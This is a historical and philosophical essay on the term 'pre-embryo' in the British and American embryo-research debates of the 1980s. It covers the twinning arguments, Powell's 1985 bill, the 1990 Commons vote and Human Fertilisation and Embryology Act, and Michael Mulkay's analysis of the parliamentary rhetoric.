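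The Jesuit theologian Richard McCormick drew a moral conclusion from this in 1991. He held that an embryo must be a single individual to be a person. An embryo that has become a single individual therefore differs in moral status, in his view, from a pre-embryo that has not, even if there are often good reasons to treat them alike.

Critics attacked both the biology and the inference. Richard Doerflinger, an official of the United States Catholic bishops' conference, argued in 1999 that the potential to twin spontaneously depends mainly on the thickness of the coat around the fertilised egg. On his account most embryos never have that potential, so the argument would apply to only a few. But the capacity to twin looks more widespread if it includes early embryos that could become two when something separates their cells. Noli's thesis on embryo splitting describes how researchers imitate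 natural twinning by dividing early embryos in the laboratory. They have done this successfully in several livestock species and have reported it in humans.

Artificial splitting gives the category only limited support, because an early embryo that can become two organisms may still be one organism beforehand. If certain flatworms are cut in half, each half grows into a complete worm, yet there was only one worm before the cut. The American physician and bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino objected separately that individuality is necessary for personhood but not sufficient. Even if scientists could say exactly when an embryo becomes an individual, they would not have shown that it becomes a person then.

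Twinning is still a problem for the claim that a person exists from fertilisation, because it is unclear which individual would hold the right to life. It is less of a problem for people who base an embryo's protection on its potential, since the chance of two children is hardly a reason to protect it less than the chance of one. In either case, a cluster of cells may be an embryo without being a settled individual, so "pre-individual" would have been a more honest term.

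### Does it matter that so many embryos fail?

Supporters of the word also pointed out that early embryos often fail to develop. More than half of all pregnancies end naturally within the first two weeks, according to *New rules for embryo models* in the Swiss research magazine Horizons. Such figures are estimates, because most of these women never know they were pregnant. A 2005 bioethics textbook by the developmental biologist Scott Gilbert and colleagues describes the pre-embryo as something that may never develop into a fetus or a newborn baby.

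This is the weakest of the three arguments, because a group's high death rate does not determine what kind of thing its members are. Fetuses miscarry too, and nobody has proposed calling them "pre-fetuses" for that reason. A better version of the argument is that some fertilised eggs never form an inner cell mass, and so never contain the cells from which a fetus could grow. Perhaps those should not count as embryos. But "pre-embryo" is a poor name for them as well, because no embryo will follow. The word also covers fertilised eggs that would develop, so it does not make the distinction on which this version of the argument depends.

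### Continuity, and what the facts can settle

In a leading article, The Spectator accepted that members of the Authority believed they had good scientific reasons for the word. But it called the word "thoroughly dishonest" to the extent that they meant it to hide the fact that life develops continuously from conception. Kischer similarly objected that development from fertilisation to birth is a continuum, so an artificial stage has no scientific value.

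Continuity alone is a weak objection to the term. Biologists often divide continuous processes into stages, and Kischer's own discipline separates the embryo from the fetus although nothing dramatic happens on the day one becomes the other. "Blastocyst" and "adolescent" are useful names for such stages, but a blastocyst, in ordinary scientific usage, is a kind of embryo, and an adolescent is a kind of human being. The name "pre-embryo" implies something that is not yet an embryo. Someone who hears it without knowing the biology might well conclude that nothing in the dish is continuous with the later fetus, which no scientist on either side believed.

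So the category is defensible as a stipulation. It refers to a real period that ends with a visible event, and during which the cells' roles are still being settled and twins can still form. The argument that the word was needed was poor, because other terms could serve the same purpose. The claim that it restored a traditional meaning was mostly wrong.

The biological facts alone don't determine how anyone should treat the cells, because each affects moral status only if one adds a moral premise, such as that rights belong only to settled individuals. Facts are still necessary. Warnock explained in an essay for BBVA OpenMind's *Ethics and Embryology* that her committee had to learn embryology because its recommendations were moral ones, and "moral judgments cannot be based on ignorance". But she did not claim that embryology alone was enough to make those judgments.

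### How the American argument turned into one about biology

In the United States, supporters of the word put the moral judgement directly into their description. In 1986 the ethics committee of the American Fertility Society, a professional body for infertility doctors and scientists, adopted "preembryo" in a report on reproductive technology. Its eleven members included Grobstein, the committee's embryologist, and McCormick, who had also been on the Ethics Advisory Board. The committee described the preembryo as a cluster of cells without even rudimentary human form, not yet established as a single individual, and said it deserves more respect than human tissue but less than actual persons. A reader who accepted the term as the current scientific one could easily accept that ethical conclusion along with the biology.

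Howard Jones, a leading IVF specialist on the committee, later called the choice of word "very fortunate", because the British Authority had picked the same one in June 1985. In the *British Medical Journal* in 1989, however, the pathologist Michael Jarmulowicz accused both bodies of "linguistic engineering" to make embryo research more palatable. McCormick replied that he could not speak for the British, but that he had attended the decisive American meeting and this had not been the motive. He admitted that he was not a biologist and had relied on Grobstein's data.

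McCormick is a fairly credible witness, partly because he was willing to criticise his own committee. In 1987 he complained that the committee claimed to have given clinics clear guidance on the "special respect" due to a preembryo when it had not. He thought it had evaded the problem while appearing to solve it. The new category therefore didn't settle the ethics even for one of its main defenders.

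In public, however, people increasingly argued about whether preembryos existed. In *Davis v. Davis*, a Tennessee divorce case, a couple disagreed over what should happen to their frozen embryos. The French geneticist Jérôme Lejeune testified in August 1989 that there was no need for a subclass called the preembryo, because "there is nothing before the embryo" except a sperm and an egg. Irving Ray King, the gynaecologist who had treated the couple with IVF, testified that "preembryo" was the accepted term until fourteen days after fertilisation. The trial judge agreed with Lejeune and found that the embryos were human beings.

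In 1992 the state's Supreme Court preferred King's account. It questioned Lejeune's expertise in infertility and medical ethics, and noted that the American Fertility Society, with its 10,000 physicians and scientists, supported the distinction. But the society's support was less independent than it appeared, because King was a member and another witness who supported the distinction, the law professor John Robertson, had served on the ethics committee that adopted the word. The size of the membership shows that a profession, or at least its representatives, used the term, but not that the term describes a natural division, much less what a court should do with a frozen embryo.

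Opponents of the term also argued from biology. O'Rahilly and his co-author Fabiola Müller called it "ill-defined" and "inaccurate" in their textbook of human embryology. Kischer and the philosopher Dianne Irving searched other textbooks for evidence that it was a hoax. Critics also tried to discredit Grobstein by calling him an expert on amphibians, although he worked on mammals. Each side claimed that only its own science was free of values.

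Some of this reflected a difference between disciplines. Developmental biologists such as Grobstein and Gilbert study how cells acquire their roles, so they may see the period before those roles are fixed as a natural unit. Anatomists who describe the form of the whole organism have less use for it. But opinion did not always follow discipline. Lee Silver, a geneticist who favoured embryo research, wrote in 1997 that IVF practitioners had embraced the word "for reasons that are political, not scientific".

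The scientists on both sides agreed about what happens in the first two weeks. Whether to call the result a preembryo was a choice about language, so the Tennessee judges could not have settled it by further observation. Both sides argued about it as though it were a discovery, which gave them the authority of science and let them spend less time defending the moral premises they really disagreed about.

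### Clarity or cosmetics?

Whether "pre-embryo" was accurate doesn't show whether people chose it sincerely or for advantage, so evidence about motive has to come from outside the embryology. McLaren's explanation was consistent. When someone called the word a "cosmetic trick", she replied that scientists used "embryo" ambiguously and that "We are not talking about cosmetics but about clarity". Her 1984 article supports her, because she had drawn the distinction before Parliament threatened the research.

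The timing of the word suggests that clarity was not the only consideration. McLaren knew of "pre-embryo" in 1984 but preferred "early embryo". The Authority adopted "pre-embryo" within months of the Commons vote, and afterwards she insisted on it. If ambiguity had been the whole problem, "conceptus", which the Medical Research Council already used, would have solved it equally well, but it doesn't imply, as "pre-embryo" does, that there is no embryo yet.

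Marieke Bigg has studied McLaren's purposes more closely than anyone else cited here. In *‘Pre-embryos’ revisited* (2017), a project summary published by the British medical charity Wellcome, which funded the work, Bigg set out to ask how McLaren used the concept as a "rhetorical device". The resulting thesis, *Anne McLaren and the Human Embryo Research Debates in Britain, 1982–1990*, is more sympathetic than this phrase suggests. In it, Bigg argues that McLaren combined scientific authority with a sense of moral purpose and needed a language that could express both. The case for research rested on the idea that biology could serve clinical aims that most people shared, such as testing embryos for inherited disease before transferring them to the uterus. Researchers were developing this technique during the same years.

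Bigg describes McLaren's method with McLaren's own term, "superimposition". McLaren layered scientific, legal, clinical, social and emotional arguments and looked for where they agreed. On this reading, "pre-embryo" was meant to serve several purposes at once, and asking whether it was science or persuasion misses her aim. This is a plausible account of her intentions but a less satisfactory defence of the word, because the public heard it from an embryologist as a biological term and had no way to see the other arguments behind it.

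The scientists Bigg interviewed years later repeatedly distanced themselves from the flexible biological case they had helped to build, and said they had simply passed on the facts. They may have believed this in the 1980s too. Stevenson observed that people can offer a persuasive definition without knowing it. A scientist who finds a distinction both true and helpful has little reason to ask whether she was drawn to it because it was true or because it was helpful.

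Some of the sharpest criticism of the term came from people who wanted the research to continue. *Nature* had encouraged the Warnock Committee to view the research favourably. Its 1987 editorial "IVF remains in legal limbo" nevertheless suggested that the government might ban the word, in a passage that the American religious magazine First Things later reprinted. The editorial called the usage "a cop-out", a pretence that the right terminology could make public conflict go away, and argued that a fertilised human egg deserves the name "embryo" as much as a fertilised frog's egg does. It added that the Vatican was more consistent on this point than the Authority.

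The writer at First Things took the editorial to concede that an embryo is a human life and that an honest debate must start there. *Nature* conceded less than that, because it left open when an embryo earns the legal respect owed to people, and said this was exactly what the controversy was about. The journal's position shows that one could use the word "embryo" from the first day and still defend experiments on embryos. Supporters of research could have done this in 1985, though they may have doubted that the public would listen.

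By 1990 the Voluntary Licensing Authority had become the Interim Licensing Authority, and it proposed using the word in the consent forms that patients signed before researchers could use their embryos. On 17 July, Lord Kennet asked whether the government was content for the forms to include "the neologism 'pre-embryo'", which he said the Department of Health, the Medical Research Council and the Warnock Committee had all avoided (Hansard, 1990). Baroness Hooper, the junior health minister, answered that the Authority could decide what wording it used. She did not dispute that the three bodies had avoided the word, though one of them, the Medical Research Council, had helped found the Authority.

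The use of "pre-embryo" in Kennet's example is harder to defend than its use in a letter to a scientific journal. A reader of *Nature* could look up the definition and argue with it. A patient in a clinic might have agreed to research on a pre-embryo but refused research on an embryo, without realising that both words could refer to the same cells.

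## How did Parliament move from a near-ban in 1985 to permission in 1990?

In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to stop experiments on human embryos. In April 1990 it rejected a ban by 364 to 193. No law on embryo research came into force in between, so the experiments remained legal.

Both Houses had debated the Warnock report in 1984, the Lords on 31 October and the Commons on 23 November, but neither debate could change the law. According to Hansard, Norman Fowler, the Secretary of State responsible for health, declined to give a government view in the Commons. He thought embryo research might need interim supervision before Parliament could legislate, with people from outside medicine and science involved, because the existing guidelines came only from professional bodies. Michael Meacher, speaking from Labour's front bench, supported research but stressed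 that the views were his own. He doubted that a statute should fix the limit at fourteen days, since there was little agreement about the right limit and laws are hard to amend.

Opponents were more forceful. Sir Bernard Braine, a senior Conservative, called the report's general effect "repellent" and hoped the Commons would make its view as plain as the Lords had. He asked how an embryo could be "just a piece of jelly" on the thirteenth day and have the full protection of the law a minute after midnight on the fourteenth. Braine slightly misdescribed the committee's proposal, which protected the embryo from fertilisation onwards, but the proposal would have made an experiment that was lawful one day a crime the next.

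### Powell's bill

Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who by then sat as an Ulster Unionist, won a place in the ballot that gives a few MPs each year time for their own bills. His Unborn Children (Protection) Bill would have made it a crime to create or possess an embryo outside the body without the Secretary of State's authority. Two doctors would apply on behalf of a named woman, and the Secretary of State could not refuse a proper application. The authority would last four months, or six with an extension, and the doctors could use the embryo only to help that woman bear a child.

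When Powell introduced the bill on 15 February 1985, he emphasised how much it would leave unchanged. It did not cover surrogacy, abortion or the source of the eggs and sperm, and doctors could still try new methods on an embryo if they hoped to improve its chance of becoming a child. But the bill would have ended the research that the Warnock Committee wanted to license, including research on the first day after fertilisation.

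Dafydd Wigley, a Welsh MP, objected that this would stop work on inherited disorders. Powell did not dispute that useful knowledge might be lost, though he suspected scientists would find other routes to it. According to Hansard, he described a "revulsion and repugnance" at the Warnock proposals, which he had found many other people shared. He did not base his case on a definition of the embryo, because he thought nobody could settle when a human being begins.

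There was some evidence for this. That morning MPs presented petitions for the protection of the embryo, and one MP said the national petition had gathered two million signatures in less than two months. He called it the largest number since the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s.

At 2.29 p.m., supporters of the bill moved to end the debate and won by 233 to 56. They needed that vote because opponents can block a private member's bill by talking until the sitting runs out of time. The House then voted by 238 to 66 to give the bill its second reading, which approves a bill in principle. Fowler and his health minister, Kenneth Clarke, voted against it. Fewer than half of all MPs took part, which was normal for a Friday, when many are in their constituencies.

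### How the bill ran out of time

After its committee stage, the bill had to return to the whole House, where opponents could again use up the time. By May it needed extra time from the government. The Spectator's *Save Life and the Bill* (1985) pointed out that the Leader of the House, the Chief Whip and the Conservative Party chairman had voted for the bill, but that most of the Cabinet had abstained. The magazine, which supported Powell, thought ministers were too divided to help him.

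Andrew Bowden, a Conservative who supported the bill, had drawn first place in a ballot for backbench motions. He proposed that on 7 June the House should continue with the bill "until any hour", so that nobody could talk it out. But Dennis Skinner, a Labour MP who had voted against the bill, moved to start a by-election in Brecon and Radnor, and such a motion takes precedence over backbench motions.

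Such motions usually go through in seconds, but this one took up most of the sitting. Hansard lists two votes on it, followed by petitions on subjects such as London's docklands and Birmingham's rates, and shows Bowden standing up at 2.15 pm, a quarter of an hour before contested business had to stop. The House never voted on his motion, and the bill died.

Ken Hargreaves, a Conservative who later tried to revive the bill, complained that a minority's tactics had thwarted the will of Parliament. According to Hansard, he said Britain must be the only western country where bills with "a huge majority" failed in this way. His complaint was reasonable, although the February majority was large partly because many MPs had stayed away. Supporters of embryo research had not persuaded the Commons in 1985, but they knew the rules of procedure well enough to stop the bill.

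### Five years without a law

Until the vote on Powell's bill, ministers had seemed likely to adopt the fourteen-day limit. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985), published eight days later, judged that the vote had probably destroyed any chance of a comprehensive law based on that limit. The government banned commercial surrogacy agencies the same year because almost everyone agreed on that issue. It issued a consultation paper on the rest of the Warnock report in 1986 and a White Paper, a statement of planned legislation, in November 1987, but did not introduce a bill until November 1989.

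The White Paper promised Parliament two alternative clauses on research, one permitting it and the other banning it. MPs and peers would choose between them in free votes, in which parties do not tell their members how to vote. This allowed a divided government to introduce a bill without first agreeing on its most controversial part.

Clarke, who was Health Secretary by 1990, defended the delay when he introduced the bill in the Commons on 2 April. He argued that each stage of discussion had produced more agreement. But according to Hansard, he made an exception for embryo research, on which he thought there would never be a consensus. His defence therefore explains the slow preparation of the other provisions better than it explains the wait for a decision on research.

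The delay also favoured supporters of the research, because scientists could keep working while Parliament waited. When another MP asked what would happen to the research if the bill failed, Clarke said that the law would remain as it was and each researcher would decide how long to keep an embryo and for what purpose. He called this totally unsatisfactory.

In practice, researchers worked under the Voluntary Licensing Authority. Its chairman, Mary Donaldson, was a former Lord Mayor of London, not a scientist. The Authority approved research projects, visited clinics and published annual reports, but it had no legal power to punish anyone. In April 1990 the health minister, Virginia Bottomley, told MPs that the government knew of no embryo research in the country without the Authority's prior approval. Secret experiments could have gone undetected, but supporters of research could point to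 five years of apparently orderly work.

This changed the question before Parliament. In 1984 Braine quoted the judge Lord Denning's warning that medical scientists could do as they liked. In February 1990 the Archbishop of York, John Habgood, told the Lords that they were deciding whether to ban research, not whether to allow it. Scientists had already been doing it for twenty years, he said, and in his view very responsibly.

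### The campaign and the Lords vote

Supporters of research responded to Powell's bill by founding a campaign group called Progress in 1985. It brought together scientists, doctors, politicians and families affected by infertility or inherited disease, and briefed members of both Houses on the purpose of the research. Even the Duke of Norfolk, who led the case for a ban in the Lords, cited a Progress pamphlet in his speech. He took it to mean that scientists did not expect to cure genetic diseases by experimenting on embryos, but wanted to identify affected embryos and discard them.

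On the evening before the Lords vote, people with inherited diseases and their families came to Westminster Hall to lobby for research. Many were in wheelchairs, and sympathetic peers gave speeches to them. Norfolk, who also met them, told the House that it was "utterly wrong" to exploit such people's stories by suggesting that research could provide miraculous cures. Lord Carter replied that the parents were not asking for a cure, but for research that would let doctors avoid implanting an affected embryo.

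Some disabled people and their families sided with the opponents of research. Norfolk had received a letter listing about 200 severely disabled people or their parents, and he had appeared on television with Alison Davis, who had spina bifida and was glad that nobody had discarded her as an embryo. Still, the lobby for embryo research did show peers which people hoped to benefit from it.

On 8 February 1990 Norfolk moved to delete the clause that permitted research. According to Hansard, the Lords rejected this by 234 to 80, then removed the alternative clause, which prohibited research, without a division. Warnock, by then a baroness, voted with the majority. Baroness Hooper and Lord Kennet, who discussed the use of "pre-embryo" on consent forms that July, both voted for the ban. But Hooper, as a junior health minister, answered for the government on some other amendments. Peers also did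 not accept an amendment from the Chief Rabbi, Lord Jakobovits, to limit research to embryos left over from treatment, a limit four of the Warnock dissenters had wanted.

### The pregnancies that scientists reported in April

Norfolk had told the Lords that embryo research had neither identified nor cured a single genetic disease, and that scientists had not yet managed to return an embryo to the womb after a biopsy, the removal of a cell for testing. The second point was out of date by 19 April, four days before the decisive Commons vote, when *Nature* published *Pregnancies from biopsied human preimplantation embryos sexed by Y-specific DNA amplification*, by Alan Handyside and colleagues at Hammersmith Hospital in London.

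The team had treated couples at risk of passing on diseases that mainly affect boys, because the faulty gene is on the X chromosome and boys have only one. They fertilised eggs in the laboratory and took one cell from each embryo about three days later, when it had six to eight cells. They then tested the cell by copying a stretch of DNA found only on the Y chromosome, which females normally lack. If the sequence was present, the embryo was male. The team transferred only female embryos, and two women were now expecting twin girls.

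The result was modest. The test revealed an embryo's sex but not whether it carried the disease, so the team would also have rejected healthy male embryos. Neither woman had yet given birth. But the paper gave MPs a concrete example of what supporters had been promising. Couples at risk of passing on a serious disease could now try to avoid it without waiting for a test during pregnancy and then considering an abortion. When Bottomley closed the Commons debate, she mentioned how much members had discussed the scientists' recent publications.

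Ann Winterton, a Conservative who wanted a ban, objected to newspaper reports that a ban would prevent such testing. She did so in a motion, *Human Fertilisation And Embryology Bill* (1990), submitted on the day the paper appeared. She pointed out that the bill had a separate provision for treatment licences, which would still allow doctors to check whether an embryo was suitable for transfer.

Her reading of the bill seems right, but it didn't fully answer the supporters. Under a ban, scientists could not have used embryos that nobody intended to transfer to develop further tests. The first human embryo to undergo a new kind of biopsy might have been one meant to become a child. Habgood had made a similar point in February, arguing that restricting research to embryos for transfer would itself be deeply immoral.

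### The Commons vote of 23 April

On the morning of the vote, each MP received a plastic model of a foetus in the post. The boxes covered half the floor of the members' post office. One MP complained that secretaries, some of whom had recently miscarried, had opened the boxes, while another defended the public's right to lobby Parliament. The models showed a foetus weeks past the latest stage at which anyone proposed to allow research.

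At eleven that night the Commons rejected the amendment to ban research by 364 votes to 193, according to Hansard. In a second vote, members chose by 362 to 189 to keep the clause permitting research in the bill.

The official result of the first vote was 364 to 193, but the Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, a campaign page on how MPs voted, gives it as 366 to 195. Each side in a Commons vote appoints two members as tellers to count the votes, and the official totals leave them out. Adding them gives the Institute's figures. The division list names William Benyon and Patrick Duffy as tellers for the ban, and Gwyneth Dunwoody and James Couchman as tellers against it.

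The leaders of the three main parties, Margaret Thatcher, Neil Kinnock and Paddy Ashdown, all voted against the ban. Ashdown had voted for Powell's bill five years earlier, as had two senior ministers, John Major and Douglas Hurd. More than fifty MPs made the same change and none moved in the other direction, according to a comparison of the two division lists.

But changes of mind account for only part of the new majority. The vote for restriction fell from 238 to 193, while the vote against it rose by almost 300. Most of the additional votes came from people who had not voted in February 1985, including MPs first elected in 1987. The first vote was therefore a poor measure of opinion in the whole House, and comparing the two results overstates how many members changed sides.

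### What the 1990 Act says

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990. It defines an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete" and extends the term to "an egg in the process of fertilisation". The government had proposed this wording in the Lords in March, as Hansard records, so that the controls would also cover about the first thirty hours after eggs and sperm are mixed. The Act never uses the word "pre-embryo". Parliament permitted research on embryos, under a definition that begins at an earlier stage than the Warnock Committee's.

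Under the Act, no licence can authorise "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak". The Act treats the streak as having appeared no later than the end of fourteen days, counted from the day the eggs and sperm are mixed and excluding any time in storage. Research on an embryo must therefore stop when the streak appears or when the fourteen days end, whichever comes first.

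One amendment would have simplified the limit by removing the streak and leaving only the count of days. According to Hansard, the speaker who opposed it argued that the streak was crucial "rather than the precise timing", because it shows whether one individual or more may develop. Warnock had valued the number because nobody could argue about it. The final text set the limit at the appearance of the streak and used the number of days to prevent disputes over when it had appeared.

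The Act replaced the voluntary system with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, a public body that could grant, vary and revoke licences. It could license research only for listed purposes, such as treating infertility, understanding miscarriage and congenital disease, improving contraception and detecting genetic abnormalities before implantation. Creating or using an embryo without a licence became a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and keeping one beyond the limit was punishable by up to ten.

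## What did Michael Mulkay find the word "pre-embryo" doing in the debate?

By 1990, supporters of research had been using the word "pre-embryo" in public for five years. Michael Mulkay, a sociologist at the University of York, studied what they could say with it that was hard to say with "embryo". Between 1991 and 1996 he published eleven articles on the British debate, followed by a book, *The Embryo Research Debate*, in 1997. His article on the word, "The Triumph of the Pre-Embryo", appeared in *Social Studies of Science* in November 1994.

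### Reading the record for patterns

Mulkay read public documents and looked for ways of arguing that recurred across speakers. He called these "discursive regularities", and *The politics of cloning* later looked for them in Parliament's debates on stem cells. *Frankenstein and the Debate over Embryo Research* (Mulkay, 1996) drew on ten major parliamentary debates from 1984 to 1990 and eighty-five press items published between December 1989 and May 1990. Mulkay got the press items from Alan Handyside, whose team had reported the pregnancies after embryo testing. Handyside had an obvious interest in the outcome, but a media-monitoring firm had made the collection by scanning every national newspaper, so there is little reason to suspect bias in the selection.

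In that article Mulkay checked each side's claims about the other against the record. He did not say whether an embryo has a right to life or whether Parliament chose correctly.

His method suits a question about a word, because a transcript shows who used the word and what they went on to argue. It is less informative about why people voted as they did, because a peer who decided for one reason may well give another in public.

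### How supporters could agree with their opponents' principle

When the debate began, both sides used the word "embryo", as the Warnock Committee had done, and opponents of the research used this to their advantage. Hansard (1984) records petitions that welcomed the committee's statement that the embryo's status was "a matter of fundamental principle". According to Hansard, a petition that MPs presented in February 1985 also welcomed the committee's proposal to protect the embryo in law, but objected to the research itself because it would "violate his/her human dignity and right to life".

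Supporters who also used the word "embryo" had to argue that the benefits justified some experiments on embryos. Michael Meacher did this for Labour in 1984, in a passage Mulkay quotes, when he listed miscarriage, birth defects, cancer and genetic disease among the problems that research might help with. But a listener who thought of an embryo as a very young human being would have heard a proposal to experiment on some human beings for the good of others.

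In a 1986 letter to *Nature*, McLaren described what exists in the first two weeks as "a mass of cells generated by the fertilized egg". Mulkay's 1994 article quotes this description, along with her statement elsewhere that individual embryonic development begins only after that period. Anyone who accepted this description could support the research and still hold that scientists must not experiment on human beings, because on her account no human being existed yet.

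Mulkay concluded that the spread of the word "helped to resolve the moral problem of embryo research", in a sentence that First Things' *Politicizing Science* reprints. He wrote that it did so "by convincing people and/or by enabling them to express their conviction" that scientists were using unformed human material and not human beings. The writer at First Things, who opposes embryo research, treats Mulkay's article as a story of propaganda defeating science. Mulkay's sentence supports much less than that, because "helped" leaves room for other causes and he does not say in it whether McLaren's description was true.

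The words "and/or" join two different effects. If "pre-embryo" convinced people, they had doubts about the research until they heard it. If it enabled them to express a conviction, they already favoured the research, perhaps for the sake of patients, but had lacked a way to say so without seeming willing to sacrifice a human being. Both kinds of people might give the same speech, so Mulkay's evidence is good for showing what people could now say, but it can't easily separate the converts from those who had agreed all along.

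### Two speeches in the Lords

Lord Rea, a doctor, spoke for the research on 8 February 1990 and used "pre-embryo" six times in a short speech. According to Hansard, he first stated his opponents' premise, that it is wrong to destroy "what is in effect a human being", and then said that he himself "fiercely defends the legitimate rights of every human being". Since he still defended the research, he must have thought these embryos were not human beings, though he never said so directly. He described the conceptus as smaller than a pin-head, without human form and far from consciousness, and asked peers to consider the choices of would-be parents as well as the rights of the conceptus.

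Rea held the combination of views that Mulkay described, condemning the destruction of human beings as firmly as any opponent of embryo research while supporting research that destroyed embryos.

Most of Rea's speech is just as convincing if "pre-embryo" is replaced with "human embryo less than fourteen days old", including what he said about size, consciousness and the hardship he had seen in families as a doctor. But his remark that fewer than a fifth of pre-embryos "develop into human beings" becomes easier to challenge. An opponent could reply that a human embryo is already a human being at an early stage, and Rea would have had to argue the point. Listeners who heard "pre-embryo" might not have noticed that the point was open to dispute.

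He also said that the research would let doctors "detect and then replace" abnormal pre-embryos with normal ones, a phrase that makes choosing between embryos sound like repairing one. But he acknowledged elsewhere in the speech that the parents would have a different child, with a different personality.

Some opponents attacked the word itself, as The Spectator did in 1986 and Lord Kennet did in July 1990. Lord Rawlinson, who had put his name to the Duke of Norfolk's amendment, attacked the idea behind the word without mentioning it. To those who said that life begins after fourteen days, he replied, "Fourteen days after what?" The count must start from something, he said, and what starts is a life. He compared that life to a river that begins as a faint spring and that somebody can cut off at any point.

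His question points to a weakness in the word. Supporters counted the fourteen days from fertilisation, so they too treated fertilisation as the start of something, but "pre-embryo" identifies that thing only as what comes before the embryo. Rawlinson's use of "life" was convenient too. The sperm and the egg were alive before they met, so life in the ordinary biological sense does not begin at fertilisation. He needed "a life", meaning an individual with a claim to protection, and whether the embryo is one was exactly what the two sides disagreed about.

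John Habgood, the Archbishop of York, warned against this kind of shift in meaning in the same debate. He pointed out that "human" can describe or evaluate. A hair found at a crime scene is a human hair, but nobody has moral obligations to it. "A being" can also mean either something that exists or a person with an independent life. Habgood supported the research, and his warning mainly counts against Rawlinson's argument. But it also applies to Rea, since a speaker who says that an embryo has yet to become a human being should say which sense he means.

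Habgood avoided "pre-embryo", observing that "we have reacted against the word". He proposed "conceptus" because he thought the Latin was obscure enough to be neutral. Lord Walton, the most expert speaker on his side, also preferred "conceptus" and mentioned "pre-embryo" only as a term some people used. Both still argued that an individual cannot be identified until the primitive streak appears. Supporters could therefore keep the category without using its most provocative name.

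Two opponents raised objections that no name for the embryo could resolve. Lord Robertson of Oakridge argued that people could not risk experimenting on the embryo unless they knew, rather than merely believed, that it was not yet a human being. Baroness Elles said that whether one called it a zygote, a conceptus or anything else, the research also affected the women who supplied the eggs. She described the side effects of the hormones that doctors gave them and said that some of them felt exploited. Other peers disputed her account, but both vocabularies left out the treatment women underwent to produce the embryos, which people can easily forget when they argue over what to call them.

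### "Unborn children" and other words on the opposing side

Opponents chose their words just as carefully. Enoch Powell's 1985 bill dealt only with embryos outside the body, many of which no woman would ever carry, yet it was called the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill. The Lords debated another bill with the same title in 1989. "Unborn" suggests a pregnancy and a coming birth, and "child" brings to mind somebody with a face. The phrase fits Stevenson's account of persuasive definition better than "pre-embryo" does, because "child" already evoked strong feelings.

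Pronouns could have the same effect. The petitioners of 1985 wrote of the embryo's "his/her" dignity, and Lord Robertson spoke of carrying out research "on him". The Duke of Norfolk, who had inherited a tendency to glaucoma, told the Lords that nobody could have cured it by experimenting on him "when I was a dot, a one-cell embryo, in July 1915". "Dot" makes the embryo sound trivial, but "I" identifies it with the elderly duke, so anyone who accepts the sentence has already accepted that he existed at fertilisation.

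The two sides also described the same event in opposite ways. Lord Harvington told peers that if doctors tested an embryo and found a serious defect, they would discard it and wash it "away down the laboratory sink". Lord Walton called talk of killing spare embryos "unjustified hyperbole", and said that doctors would simply allow such a blastocyst to degenerate naturally. Harvington's version is more vivid but leaves out the suffering that the test was meant to prevent. Walton's makes the embryo's death sound like something that merely happens, although somebody would have looked at the test result and decided not to transfer the embryo.

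Still, anyone who hears "unborn child" applied to a single cell can tell that the speaker is taking a moral position, whereas "pre-embryo" may pass for a scientific finding. But opponents wanted scientific authority too. Norfolk claimed that "every text book in the world on anatomy" puts the start of human life at fertilisation.

### Hope, fear and Frankenstein

The word was part of a larger pattern. In *Rhetorics of Hope and Fear in the Great Embryo Debate*, Mulkay (1993) identified two ways of talking about research in the final parliamentary debate. Supporters expressed hope for the children and cures that research might bring, and opponents expressed fear about what would happen to society if nobody restrained the scientists. He connected these ways of talking with different ideas about who belongs to the human community and where the moral boundary around research should lie.

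"Pre-embryo" fitted easily into the language of hope. If the early embryo is outside the human community, the only people involved are the infertile couple, the family with an inherited disease and the doctor trying to help them. Counting the embryo as a member adds a victim, and the benefits then have to justify what happens to him or her. Opponents might reasonably say that no benefit could justify it.

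In his study of Frankenstein, Mulkay checked a claim by the IVF pioneer Robert Edwards. Edwards had written in 1989 that much of the opposition to embryo research came from science fiction, and that Frankenstein or Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* loomed over every discussion. Some newspaper coverage supported him. When the government published its White Paper in November 1987, *The Sun* printed a still from a Frankenstein film, and *Today* ran the headline "Clamp on Frankenstein Scientists".

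In eighty-five press items from the final months of the debate, Mulkay found more than thirty that strongly opposed the research and only one that openly drew on science fiction, an extract from *Brave New World*. The popular papers had turned to stories about contented mothers with healthy IVF babies, and as the pro-research lobby became better organised, its stories came to dominate the coverage.

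The pattern in Parliament was similar. In the five main debates between 1984 and 1988, Mulkay found four uses of science fiction by opponents. In one, Baroness Masham recalled a film about a man made in a laboratory who escaped and "did all kinds of terrible things". Mulkay's notes list six uses by supporters, mostly to suggest that opponents had confused real research with a horror story. The difference is too small to show that supporters were more inclined to invoke science fiction. But judging by opponents' explicit references, Edwards was wrong to treat science fiction as a main source of the opposition.

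Supporters kept hearing Frankenstein in speeches that never mentioned him. Mulkay thought they were responding to the kind of story the speeches told. In 1988 the Conservative MP Sir Trevor Skeet asked where research would lead in two lifetimes, and described children grown entirely in the laboratory, cloning, mixtures of species and scientists who carried on in secret. He admitted that this was hypothetical. Mulkay found the same elements in many opposing speeches, including a distant future, powerful scientists and laws too weak to control them. Mad-scientist films have these elements too, so such speeches were easy to dismiss as fiction.

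Supporters also told stories about the future. Meacher, who had complained of "fantasies of futuristic horror", suggested in the same speech that embryo cells might one day repair an adult's heart, brain or liver. His opponents could call him too optimistic, but they had no famous genre of hopeful laboratory fiction to link him with. Mulkay therefore thought that the Frankenstein story, which is a warning about science, had probably helped the scientists. He added that nobody could know how far this affected the result.

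His explanation is persuasive about the speeches and more speculative about what supporters believed. Some may have sincerely thought that their opponents were too influenced by films, while others may have found it useful to say so. Either way, the claim allowed them to avoid the question of what a new power over reproduction might lead to. That question was reasonable even if Skeet's predictions were unlikely, because answering it is part of deciding whether to permit the new power.

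### Galileo in the House of Lords

Mulkay also examined how speakers used the supposed conflict between science and religion, and he called one article "Galileo and the embryos". In the debate of 8 February, Lord Hailsham, a former Lord Chancellor, said that banning the research would use the criminal law to do what the religious experts had done to Galileo, and that this approach had failed every time in history. He said that those who thought the research immoral were free to take no part in it.

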